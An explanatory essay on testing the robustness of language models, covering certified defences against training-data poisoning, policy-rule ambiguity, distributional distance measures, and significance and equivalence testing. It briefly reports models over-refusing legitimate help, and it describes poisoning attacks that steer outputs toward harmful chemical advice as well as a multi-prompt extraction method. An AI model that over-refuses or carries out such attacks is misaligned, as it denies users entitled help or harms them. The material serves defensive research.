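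A hypothetical vote shows why validity is easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of the cleaning advice, with 10 votes for "You", 9 for "To" and 1 for "Use". A single corrupted example could move a vote from "You" to "To" and change the winner, so the token has no guaranteed stability. Suppose also that the harmful reply starts with "Mix", which has no votes. For "Mix" to win, the attacker has to move seven votes to it, four from "You" and three from "To", which leaves those two with six each. The output is therefore guaranteed to stay valid with up to six corrupted examples, although even one could change it.

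The experiments show a similar gap. With five corrupted examples and 20 models based on OLMo 1B, the first token was provably stable for 70% of prompts and provably valid for 99%. The guaranteed stretch of text averaged 1.4 tokens for stability and 19.3 for validity. The validity tests used a lower sampling temperature, which makes outputs less random, so the comparison is approximate.

In a larger experiment, 500 models voted on which software tool an agent should call. For the median request, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to cause a different valid call. But the models chose the right tool only 67% of the time, and the proof applies equally to wrong choices. Each response took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the untrained baseline, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the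 delay.

None of this covers changes to the prompt, which are the focus of most robustness tests. The proof also depends on which harmful outputs are listed. If the list includes "mix bleach with ammonia" but not "combine ammonia and bleach", the attacker may still be able to produce the second phrase.

### When the rules are vague, conflicting or incomplete

Real policies contain rules that reasonable people interpret differently. Fable 5.1 gave more harmful responses than Opus 5, and the difference came mostly from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly and flagged many that discouraged drug use. A clinic that works with drug users might want the advice on safer injecting.

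Refusal rates in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* also varied by subject. The models turned down 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, where the line between help and harm is harder to draw. When a rule is vague, a tester can report a range. If 2% of replies clearly break the rule and graders disagree about another 3%, the violation rate lies between 2% and 5%. The model then meets a limit of 5% and fails a limit of 1%, but the tester can't say whether it meets a limit of 3% until the rule is clearer. Errors by automated graders add to the uncertainty.

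Conflicting rules can leave no acceptable output. Suppose the shop requires a plain yes or no in the first reply, forbids "yes" before the customer confirms having the receipt, and forbids "no" when the return is allowed. The customer with the unopened kettle hasn't mentioned a receipt, so every reply breaks a rule. The chatbot's violation rate is 100% because of a fault in the policy. If the shop ranks its rules, the tester can excuse breaking one when that was necessary to obey a higher-ranked rule. The ranking then becomes part of the definition of robustness, and two shops that rank the same rules differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same replies.

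Rules can also be consistent and wrong. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people get around rules even when those rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A test based on a policy that forbids such help would count these refusals as perfect compliance.

The hardest cases for this definition are harms that no rule mentions. If a customer asks how to clean the kettle and the shop's chatbot recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals, the chatbot breaks none of the rules about returns. The shop could add the rule "do not give harmful advice", which covers this case but brings back the problem of vagueness. Developers therefore keep revising their rules and tests. Anthropic recently replaced its test for online influence campaigns with one that includes less obvious manipulation, such as requests that look like ordinary editing or debugging. The new test also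 counts partial help as harmful, so the same model can score differently on the two tests.

Some harms are visible only across many replies. Suppose paraphrase B is how people tend to write when English is their second language. The chatbot would ask 34% of them for the receipt before telling them the rule, compared with 4% of other customers. Asking for the receipt first is allowed, and the violation rate is 6% for both groups, so the unequal treatment shows up only when someone compares how often each group gets each kind of reply.

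## Robustness as a bounded shift in the output distribution

A tester can find that kind of unequal treatment by comparing how often the chatbot gives each type of reply to each group. Some researchers make this comparison the whole test. They treat robustness as a property of the output distribution and require the distribution to move very little when the input changes:

$$D\big(P(\cdot \mid x),\, P(\cdot \mid x')\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x' \in N(x)$$

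Here $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $N(x)$ is again the set of permitted perturbations. Two runs on the same input can give different replies, but this definition does not count that as a shift, because both come from the same distribution and the distance is zero. The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of $D$ and on what counts as an output.

### Four measures of distance

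Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review ten measures and the inequalities that connect them. The easiest to interpret is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event:

$$TV(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

An event $A$ is any set of outputs. In the kettle example, the three kinds of reply change by 12, 3 and 9 percentage points under paraphrase A, so the distance is half their sum of 0.24, or 0.12. Under paraphrase B it is 0.30.

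Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It depends on which distribution comes first, and it is infinite if $P$ can produce an output that $Q$ cannot. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (P + Q)/2$:

$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q \,\|\, M)$$

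It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

Wasserstein distance also needs a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The Wasserstein distance is then the smallest average distance that outputs must move to turn the first distribution into the second. Suppose the shop sets a distance of 0.1 between the two acceptable kinds of reply and a distance of 1 between either of them and "No". Paraphrase B moves 30% of the replies a distance of 0.1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.03.

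| Measure | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B | What a limit of ε guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.12 | 0.30 | No event changes in probability by more than ε |
| Kullback–Leibler (original first) | 0.05 | 0.28 | No event changes by more than √(ε/2) |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.01 | 0.08 | No event changes by more than √(2ε) |
| Wasserstein (shop's costs) | 0.09 | 0.03 | No average score changes by more than ε, if the score never differs between two outputs by more than their cost |

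Because of the square roots, a small divergence limit can allow a larger change in an event's probability. A Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.01 allows a change of 7 percentage points, and a Jensen–Shannon limit of 0.01 allows 14.

The first three measures rank B as the larger shift, but the shop's rule ranks A as larger because only A produces more wrong answers. Wasserstein distance gives the same ranking as the rule because the shop set the costs to reflect how bad it considers a wrongful "No". If every change cost 1, Wasserstein distance would equal total variation.

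### Why raw text does not work

These calculations compare three kinds of reply. Comparing exact texts instead would make the test useless. Suppose the chatbot gives the same advice under two wordings of the prompt, but ends every reply with "Thanks for asking" under one and "Happy to help" under the other. The two distributions have no text in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite.

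Estimating the distance from samples is also a problem because long replies rarely repeat word for word. Two samples from the same distribution may have no reply in common, and the distance between the samples would again be 1.

Small edits to a prompt can easily change the text of the reply. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) made five small edits to each of 20 prompts, such as inserting a word or changing the punctuation, and had GPT-4o-mini pick the most probable token at every step. Only 5% of the edited prompts produced exactly the same reply as the original prompt.

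Maloyan proposes comparing next-token probabilities along one fixed reply $y^*$, usually the model's own reply to the original prompt. At each position $t$, the tester supplies the same earlier tokens and compares the model's probabilities for the next token under the two prompts. The stability measure is

$$R_{stab} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_{x'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} JS\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t}),\, P(\cdot \mid x', y^*_{<t})\big)\right]$$

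where $T$ is the length of the reply and base-2 logarithms keep the divergence between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the probabilities did not move. Because both prompts share the earlier tokens, a different first word no longer makes the rest of the comparison meaningless.

But the measure averages over positions. Suppose that at one position in a 50-token reply, the original prompt always leads to "can" and the paraphrase always leads to "cannot", while the other 49 positions do not change. The stability score is 0.98, although the advice has reversed. Switching from "Yes" to "Sure" at one position would give the same score. Maloyan acknowledges that a limit on this average does not directly limit the change in the probability of a bad output, and he leaves limiting that change as an open problem.

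His experiment gave an average stability of 0.115, with a standard deviation of 0.139 across prompts. But he compared separately generated replies, while the definition requires a fixed one. Once two replies diverge, position 12 in one no longer corresponds to position 12 in the other, so the low score is weak evidence that the model's advice was unstable.

### Comparing classes of output

The alternative is to group the outputs first and compare the probabilities of the groups. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt gives the two phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The total variation distance between the two prompts' distributions is 0.25 over phrases but zero over groups, because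 the combined probability of an urgent reply is 0.60 both times.

Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, develops this idea into a theory for AI systems that write code. He defines classes relative to an observer, a function that keeps certain facts about an output and discards the rest. Two outputs are equivalent if the observer keeps the same facts about both. If $R$ is the resulting equivalence and $c$ runs over its classes, the distance is

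$$d_R(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|$$

Mathematicians call a set of classes a quotient, so Priami calls this quotient total variation.

An observer that records only the returned list puts a program that returns a sorted copy of a list in the same class as one that sorts the original list in place and returns it. An observer that also records the final state of the original list separates them, which matters if another part of the software still needs the old order. Adding facts to an observer can raise the distance or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, so a small distance under a coarse observer doesn't show that the distance is small under a finer one.

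In the kettle example, merging the two acceptable kinds of reply into one class lowers the distance from 0.12 to 0.09 for paraphrase A and from 0.30 to 0 for paraphrase B. With a limit of 0.10, both paraphrases fail under three classes and pass under two. Paraphrase A passes under two classes even though it more than doubles the share of wrong answers. As with unchanged meaning, the verdict depends on how the tester forms the classes.

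Some replies will fit none of the classes, and the tester should give them a class of their own. Suppose 80% of replies are off topic under both wordings, and the other replies are 10% "yes" and 10% "no" of the total under one wording and 13% "yes" and 7% "no" under the other. The distance is 0.03. If the tester drops the off-topic replies and rescales the others, the split changes from 50–50 to 65–35, and the distance becomes 0.15. Dixon proves that rescaling can multiply the distance by at most $2/m$, where $m$ is the smaller share of replies that fit the declared classes, so the limit here is a factor of ten.

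### An error budget for several steps

Many AI products work in several steps. A coding system might turn a request into a specification, write a program and then test it. Priami calls a step compatible if equivalent inputs always give the same probabilities over output classes. A compatible step cannot increase the distance between two distributions.

To see why, suppose the distance before the step is 0.05. We can pair up the runs under the two prompts so that 95% of the pairs start in the same class. For each class, both members of such a pair have the same chance of ending there after the step. Only the other 5% can create a difference, so the distance afterwards is at most 0.05.

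Real steps are seldom exactly compatible. Priami defines a step's defect as the largest distance it can create between the outputs for two equivalent inputs. The defects add up:

$$d_{\text{final}} \le d_{\text{initial}} + \sum_i \text{defect}_i$$

If two requests lead to specifications 0.02 apart, and the writing and testing steps have defects of 0.03 and 0.01, the final distributions are at most 0.06 apart. A team can measure each step separately and see which one adds the most to this bound. But the bound adds up the worst case at every step. For an agent that takes 40 steps with a defect of 0.03 each, the bound is 1.2, which guarantees nothing because the distance can't exceed 1.

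The defect is also hard to establish by testing, because it covers every pair of equivalent inputs. Priami's statistical guarantee applies to the pairs the tester sampled, and an untested paraphrase could produce a larger distance.

His demonstration uses a small constructed example, with a few prompts about sorting, six short programs and probabilities that he chose himself rather than measured in a deployed model. He ran the programs on all 121 lists of up to four numbers drawn from −1, 0 and 1. Three prompts that asked for a sorted copy in different words had the same class probabilities. A fourth prompt had a 5% chance of being taken as a request to sort in place. Its distance from the first prompt was 0.05 at the specification step, 0.0275 after the programs were written and 0.005 after the checker ran. These results show that the calculations work as the theory predicts, but not that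 any real model has compatible steps.

Dixon measured class distances in two deployed models, GPT-4.1-mini and a small OpenAI model from 2024. He restricted each model to three answer codes and read their probabilities directly. Adding an irrelevant administrative sentence to the prompt moved the class probabilities by an average of 0.047 in one model and 0.072 in the other. Replacing a piece of evidence with contradictory evidence, which was supposed to change the answer, moved them by 0.174 and 0.258. With only 12 scenarios per model, the averages are uncertain.

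Dixon also converted the codes' probabilities into estimates of the underlying situation and checked whether the estimates stayed within a set margin. They stayed within it for 94% and 100% of paraphrases, but for only 71% and 81% of prompts that put the evidence before the definitions. A tester who tries only paraphrases could miss this sensitivity to order.

### How many replies the test needs

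With free text, the tester usually has to estimate the class probabilities from repeated runs. Priami gives a sufficient number of replies per wording:

$$N \ge \frac{m^2}{2\tau^2}\ln\frac{4mM}{\delta}$$

Here $m$ is the number of classes, $M$ the number of pairs of wordings, τ the allowed error in the distance and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. For three classes, one pair, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives about 9,900 replies per wording. With ten classes instead of three, it gives about 134,000.

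Priami's formula overestimates the number of replies needed because it bounds the error in each class separately and then adds the bounds. Total variation is the largest difference over events, so we can apply the same inequality (Hoeffding's) directly to the difference for each event. This requires about 1,900 replies per wording for three classes and about 4,000 for ten. The 100 replies per wording in the kettle example are too few by either method. They limit the error to 0.50 by Priami's formula and 0.22 by the direct calculation, both larger than the 0.12 measured for paraphrase A.

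Both calculations assume independent runs of an unchanged model. If the provider updates the model during testing, the samples come from two distributions and the guarantee no longer applies.

### What one limit covers

The best argument for this definition is that a single limit covers every event the classes can express. If the class distance is at most 0.05, the probability of any class or combination of classes can change by at most 5 percentage points. This holds even for events nobody thought to test, so a shop that writes a new rule next year can apply the old result to it, as long as the classes separate replies that follow the rule from replies that break it.

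The limit also bounds much of what the other definitions measure. If a score runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the class, its average cannot fall by more than 0.05. The violation rate of any rule about the classes cannot rise by more than that. If the two wordings come from different groups of customers, the limit also bounds the difference in how often each group gets each kind of reply, which a violation rate can miss.

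A related result in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) is that if a statement's probability exceeds a threshold by more than ε, a shift of at most ε cannot bring it below that threshold. The kettle chatbot gives acceptable replies 94% of the time under the original wording. Any wording that shifts the output distribution by at most 0.12 must therefore give acceptable replies at least 82% of the time, so a shop that requires 80% can accept all such wordings. The limit on the shift needs to hold only for a declared list of statements, which makes it easier to meet. But if the shop lists only "the reply is wrong", it is again testing a single rule.

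A system can stay within the limit even if its original distribution was bad. Priami writes that a replacement for one part of a system, if it causes only a small shift, "behaves like the baseline but may reproduce its errors", and he recommends reporting robustness and correctness separately. An improvement can also exceed the limit. If a paraphrase raised the kettle chatbot's acceptable replies from 94% to 100%, the distance would be at least 0.06, and the paraphrase would fail a limit of 0.05. The tester could limit only the increases in bad classes, but that requires deciding which classes are bad, as in a rule-based test.

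### Rare and catastrophic outputs

Total variation weights all changes in probability equally, regardless of how harmful the reply is. With ε = 0.01, a common harmless reply may go from 60% to 61%, or a catastrophic one from 0 to 1%, which could mean 10,000 catastrophic replies in a million conversations. Lowering ε is not practical if the evidence has to come from sampling, because Priami's formula would require about 25 trillion replies per wording to measure the distance to within one in a million.

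One solution is to limit the ratio between the probabilities instead of the difference. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use a ratio to compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a particular copyrighted work. A robustness tester can put the original wording in place of the safe model:

$$P(E \mid x') \le 2^k\, P(E \mid x) \quad \text{for every event } E$$

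With $k = 1$, a perturbation can at most double the probability of any event. An output with a one-in-a-million chance can rise to at most two in a million, and an impossible output stays impossible.

The ratio still wrongly rates B as the worse paraphrase when it covers all three kinds of kettle reply. Asking for the receipt becomes 8.5 times as common under B, while the largest increase under A is a factor of 2.5, for "No". The ratio matches the shop's view if it covers only "No", since it is then 2.5 for A and 1 for B. A sensible standard could therefore combine a total variation limit for ordinary classes with a ratio limit for the few that would do serious harm.

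An ordinary Kullback–Leibler limit is not a substitute, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. If the probability of a catastrophic output rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one can be only about 0.013. Vyas and his co-authors show that an average limit can still limit the probability of events if the ratio is rarely far from its typical value, but their bound then includes an extra probability δ and is of little use for events rarer than δ. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) mainly uses the average form, to limit how far a model's whole output may diverge from that of a safe model.

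Sampling cannot establish the ratio by which a paraphrase changes the probability of an event that never appears in the sample. If 10,000 replies contain no catastrophe, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%, but not whether a paraphrase multiplied it by 2 or by 1,000. A guaranteed limit on that ratio has to come from the way the system is built.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, build such a system with a second, smaller language model, called a guide, which they train only on text about the permitted subject. The main model drafts a reply to the prompt. The system then compares the draft's probability under the main model with its probability under the guide, which never sees the prompt. If the ratio is too high, the system discards the draft and tries again, up to $T$ times, before declining to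 answer. For a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens, the result is

$$P(y \mid x) \le 2^{kn} \cdot T \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

where $G(y)$ is the reply's probability under the guide and $k$ is now an allowance per token. The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so one calculation covers every paraphrase, typo and attack. Emde and colleagues estimate that a service with ten requests a second that can tolerate one failure a year needs a limit of about one in a billion.

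Their limit applies to each exact text, however, so the problem with raw text returns. If there are a billion ways to word the same dangerous advice, each can have a probability of at most one in a billion while their total probability approaches 1. Adding up the limits for all forbidden replies would solve this, but the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, so nobody can list them all. The allowance also grows with length. With $k = 1$ and a single attempt, a 20-token reply can be about a million times as likely as it is under the guide.

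A ratio limit for each prompt also becomes weaker as prompts accumulate. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the limit of Vyas and colleagues and still let a user recover copyrighted text word for word. One of his methods uses a fixed series of prompts that each reveal a few bits of the training data. Suppose the safe model answers each prompt with a random 0 or 1, while the real model always gives the next bit of a hidden text. The real model is twice as likely as the safe one to give the right bit, so every reply meets the limit with $k = 1$. After 1,000 prompts the user has 1,000 correct bits, which the safe model would produce with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

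## Telling the effect of a perturbation from sampling chance

Under any of the five definitions, a tester has a limited number of replies, which would vary even if the input stayed the same. Before attributing a change to a paraphrase, the tester has to know how much the replies would change by chance.

The quickest check is to ask once before the perturbation and once after. If the kettle chatbot gets the original question both times, it gives an acceptable reply and then a wrong one in 5.6% of tries (0.94 × 0.06). If the second question is paraphrase A, the same sequence occurs in 14.1% of tries (0.94 × 0.15). Seeing this sequence once is weak evidence that the paraphrase is harmful, because it is only 2.5 times as likely with paraphrase A as with no change. With paraphrase A, both replies are acceptable in 80% of tries, so the tester would usually notice nothing.

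Most evaluations still run each prompt once, according to Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. In such a study, chance variation gets mixed into whatever the researchers are comparing, so prompts can look more influential than they are.

### Splitting the variance

Repeating each prompt makes it possible to separate chance from wording. Let $Y$ again be the score of a reply, $D$ the test item and $P$ the wording. The law of total variance, which gave the two-part split in Brittlebench, extends to three parts:

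$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{items}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D, P])\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D, P)\big]}_{\text{repeated runs}}$$

The kettle test has only one item, so the variance due to items is zero. With pass rates of 0.94, 0.85 and 0.94, the variance due to wording is 0.0018 and the variance between runs is 0.0801. Wording accounts for only 2% of the total, even though paraphrase A more than doubles the wrong answers. The share is small because a single pass-or-fail reply is a very noisy measurement, so testers who report shares of variance should also report the pass rates.

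Sampling chance can also be mistaken for an effect of the perturbation. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the spread in a model's replies comes from paraphrasing the question, and points out that the measured share is well above zero even for a model that ignores wording completely. If the tester averages $n$ replies to each paraphrase, the averages still differ by chance, so the measured share is about $1/n$.

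In their results for Llama 2-Chat on trivia questions, the share was 38% with two paraphrases and six replies to each, against a baseline of 17%. With six paraphrases and two replies to each, the share rose to 53.5%, but the baseline rose to 50%. With one reply per paraphrase, the baseline would be 100%, and the tester could not separate the effect of wording from chance.

### How much replies vary between runs

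Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. A program scored the ideas for originality and counted them.

| Source of variance | Originality (%) | Number of ideas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| Repeated runs | 10.6 | 33.7 |

The same prompts affected one score far more than chance did and the other far less, so a tester can't assume that noise measured on one metric applies to another.

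However, the 36% for originality does not measure fragility, because only four of the ten prompts were small variations on the basic one, such as a rewording or added spelling mistakes. Five others used strategies meant to make the ideas more original, such as a creative persona. The 11% for repeated runs may also look low because each originality score is an average over all the ideas in a reply, typically about 48, and single ideas would vary more.

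In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) compared noise with the differences researchers want to detect. They asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, using 30 wordings of the instructions and ten repeats of one wording. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across wordings to that across repeats. The sum exceeded the spread between the models' average answers in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

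Adding the two standard deviations overstates the combined noise, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge, because independent errors partly cancel. They also tested each wording only once, and the commercial models were sampling at random at that stage, so those models' figures for wording include some chance variation. The result is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but it doesn't show how much of the noise came from the wording.

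### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

The obvious way to remove sampling chance is to set the temperature to zero. The model should then always pick the most probable token and so give the same reply to the same prompt.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero often doesn't reduce variation between runs. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies on six tasks, 30 times each. The strategies included writing out intermediate steps, voting among several answers and searching a tree of partial solutions. For a subset of strategies and tasks, it also varied the temperature. Scores varied about as widely from run to run at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely.

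Potatmitis and colleagues do not determine the cause. Some of the strategies include their own random steps, and the companies that host the models may process identical requests differently.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces one such difference to arithmetic. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

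A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The number of requests in the batch can change how the processor divides up its additions, and therefore the order in which it performs them. The resulting differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and therefore change the rest of the reply. The user can't control this, because the batch size depends on how busy the server is.

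Thinking Machines asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how to run another widely used language model program deterministically.

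These fixes make a test repeatable, but a changed answer on one question still doesn't show whether the model has a systematic weakness or was just near a tie between two tokens. An extra space in the prompt also changes the model's internal calculations, and can tip a near-tie just as a larger batch can. To tell the two explanations apart, the tester needs many questions or many harmless variants of the prompt. Without such a fix, it also helps to alternate between the original and perturbed prompts during testing, so that a busy server affects both equally.

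### A significance test for free text

For free text without an answer key, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that needs only a way to measure similarity. They call it distribution-based perturbation analysis:

1. **Sample.** Collect $k$ replies to the original prompt and $k$ to the perturbed one.
2. **Compare replies.** Compute the similarity of every pair of original replies. Then compute the similarity of every original reply to every perturbed reply. Rauba and colleagues use the cosine between sentence embeddings.
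3. **Measure the gap.** Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities. This is the effect size, $T$.
4. **Shuffle.** Pool all $2k$ replies, deal them at random into two groups of $k$, and recalculate the effect size. Repeat this $B$ times.
5. **Find the p-value.** Count how often a shuffled effect size is at least as large as $T$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + B}$$

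If the perturbation has no effect, the labels "original" and "perturbed" are arbitrary, and the real grouping should look like any random one. A small p-value means few random groupings produced a gap as large as the real one. The tester shuffles replies rather than similarities because similarities that share a reply are not independent. Shuffling also saves money because it reuses the same $2k$ replies.

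Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a healthcare question by adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers much the same and four other roles to change them. The table gives some of the effect sizes, with bold type for p-values below 0.05.

| Added role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | **0.41** |
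| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.24** |
| Comedian | **0.32** | 0.24 | **0.36** | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | **0.26** | **0.31** | 0.18 |
| Child | 0.27 | **0.33** | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The two GPT models mostly behaved as expected. None of the medical roles produced a significant change in either model, but five of the eight tests with other roles showed one. Gemma 2 9B showed almost the reverse pattern. Two finite samples of similarities differ somewhat even when the prompt has no effect, so an effect size of about 0.2 does not mean that a fifth of the answer changed.

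Whether an effect is significant also depends on the embedding model. With OpenAI's Ada embeddings, the doctor role had an effect of 0.21, which was not significant. With three other embedding models, its effect was only 0.03 to 0.07 but was significant each time, as were the effects of all the other roles. The child role had the largest effect with all four models. Rauba and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method picks up real differences in meaning, but a tester who looked only at significance would reach opposite conclusions about the doctor role depending on the embedding model.

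The paper also describes the significance decisions as consistent across distance measures, but its own results don't support this. Jensen–Shannon divergence flagged two of the eight roles as significant, while energy distance flagged all eight.

The test can also miss a change because it doesn't compare perturbed replies with each other. Suppose a chatbot says "yes" and "no" equally often before a perturbation and always says "yes" after it, and that two replies have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. About half the pairs of original replies match, and so do about half the pairs of one original and one perturbed reply. The effect size is therefore close to zero, and the test doesn't detect the change. Swapping the two prompts would reveal it, as would including the similarities among the perturbed replies.

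### Why finding no difference proves little

The kettle chatbot gave 6 wrong answers in 100 to the original question and 15 in 100 to paraphrase A. A standard test for two proportions divides the difference by its standard error under the assumption of no effect:

$$z = \frac{0.15 - 0.06}{\sqrt{0.105 \times 0.895 \times \frac{2}{100}}} \approx 2.1$$

Here 0.105 is the rate of wrong answers in both samples combined. The p-value is about 0.04, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. A continuity correction, which accounts for wrong answers coming in whole numbers, raises it to about 0.065. So whether the difference between 15 and 6 is significant depends on which accepted version of the test one uses.

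A sample of 100 replies per wording is too small to reliably detect a difference between true rates of 6% and 15%. With no correction, a test on that sample finds a significant difference only about 55% of the time. Raising that chance, called the power of the test, to 80% takes roughly 180 replies per wording.

Paraphrase B produced 6 wrong answers, the same number as the original. The estimated difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −6.6 to +6.6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with the paraphrase doubling the rate of wrong answers. Failing to detect a change therefore does not show robustness, and a developer who tests less is more likely to miss a change.

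The same mistake can make noisy models look robust. In the study by Rauba and colleagues, GPT-4's answers changed significantly when it was told to act as a comedian, but those of SmolLM-135M, a very small model, did not. The small model's answers may vary too much for the instruction's effect to be detected, or the model may be unable to follow the instruction.

A benchmark with many questions offers another way to gain statistical power. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems. If two models each solve about half of them and the tester compares only the totals, the scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

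The same method works for one model under two wordings. But averaging removes only the noise between runs. If the result is meant to apply to other coding problems, the choice of these 164 adds uncertainty that more runs cannot reduce.

### Testing for sameness

Almost any edit changes a model's probabilities slightly, so a large enough sample will make almost any edit significant in a test of "no difference". Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 replies to each question, the share of "yes" was 87.0% for one and 94.8% for the other, and the p-value was practically zero. One description of the experiment also has "a great man" in the second question, so the dots may not be the only cause. A change of about 8 points isn't trivial, but with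 enough replies the test would also have flagged a change of a tenth of a point.

Equivalence testing deals with both problems by assuming that the true change is at least Δ in either direction unless the data refute it. The tester sets this margin Δ in advance as the largest acceptable change. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes the usual method, called two one-sided tests. One test must reject a change of −Δ or lower, and the other a change of +Δ or higher, each at the 5% level. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

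The table applies this to the kettle chatbot, using the real sample of 100 replies per wording and a hypothetical sample of 400 per wording with the same rates.

| Replies per wording | Wrong answers, original and paraphrase | Change in points (90% interval) | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% and 6% | 0 (−5.5 to 5.5) | Undecided | Equivalent |
| 100 | 6% and 15% | 9 (1.9 to 16.1) | Undecided | Undecided |
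| 400 | 6% and 6% | 0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| 400 | 6% and 15% | 9 (5.5 to 12.5) | Change too large | Undecided |

A small sample now leads to "undecided" instead of an undeserved pass. If a paraphrase has no effect, the tester needs about 390 replies per wording for an 80% chance of confirming that the rate of wrong answers changes by less than 5 points, and about 2,400 for a margin of 2 points. A shop that only needs to rule out an increase in wrong answers can run just that test, which takes about 280 replies per wording for the 5-point margin.

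A change can be both statistically significant and small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a margin of 10 points between the languages. Twelve models met it, and four of them also showed statistically significant differences in a separate test, but none of those differences exceeded 4.8 points.

The conclusion then depends heavily on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of model designs, 5 of 10 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the error measure, and all 10 were with a margin of 0.03. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) justifies its margin of 0.25 rating points by noting that it is well below half the standard deviation of the ratings. That rule would not suit the shop, because how much the replies vary has no bearing on how many wrongful refusals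 its customers should tolerate. The tester should base the margin on the harm a change would do and set it before seeing the data.

Stating an equivalence margin doesn't make up for having little data. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports equivalence within 5 points based on three runs per condition. It acknowledges that a paired comparison of the 5,000 individual answers would have been stronger, and would have needed no more runs if the records had linked the answers in each pair.

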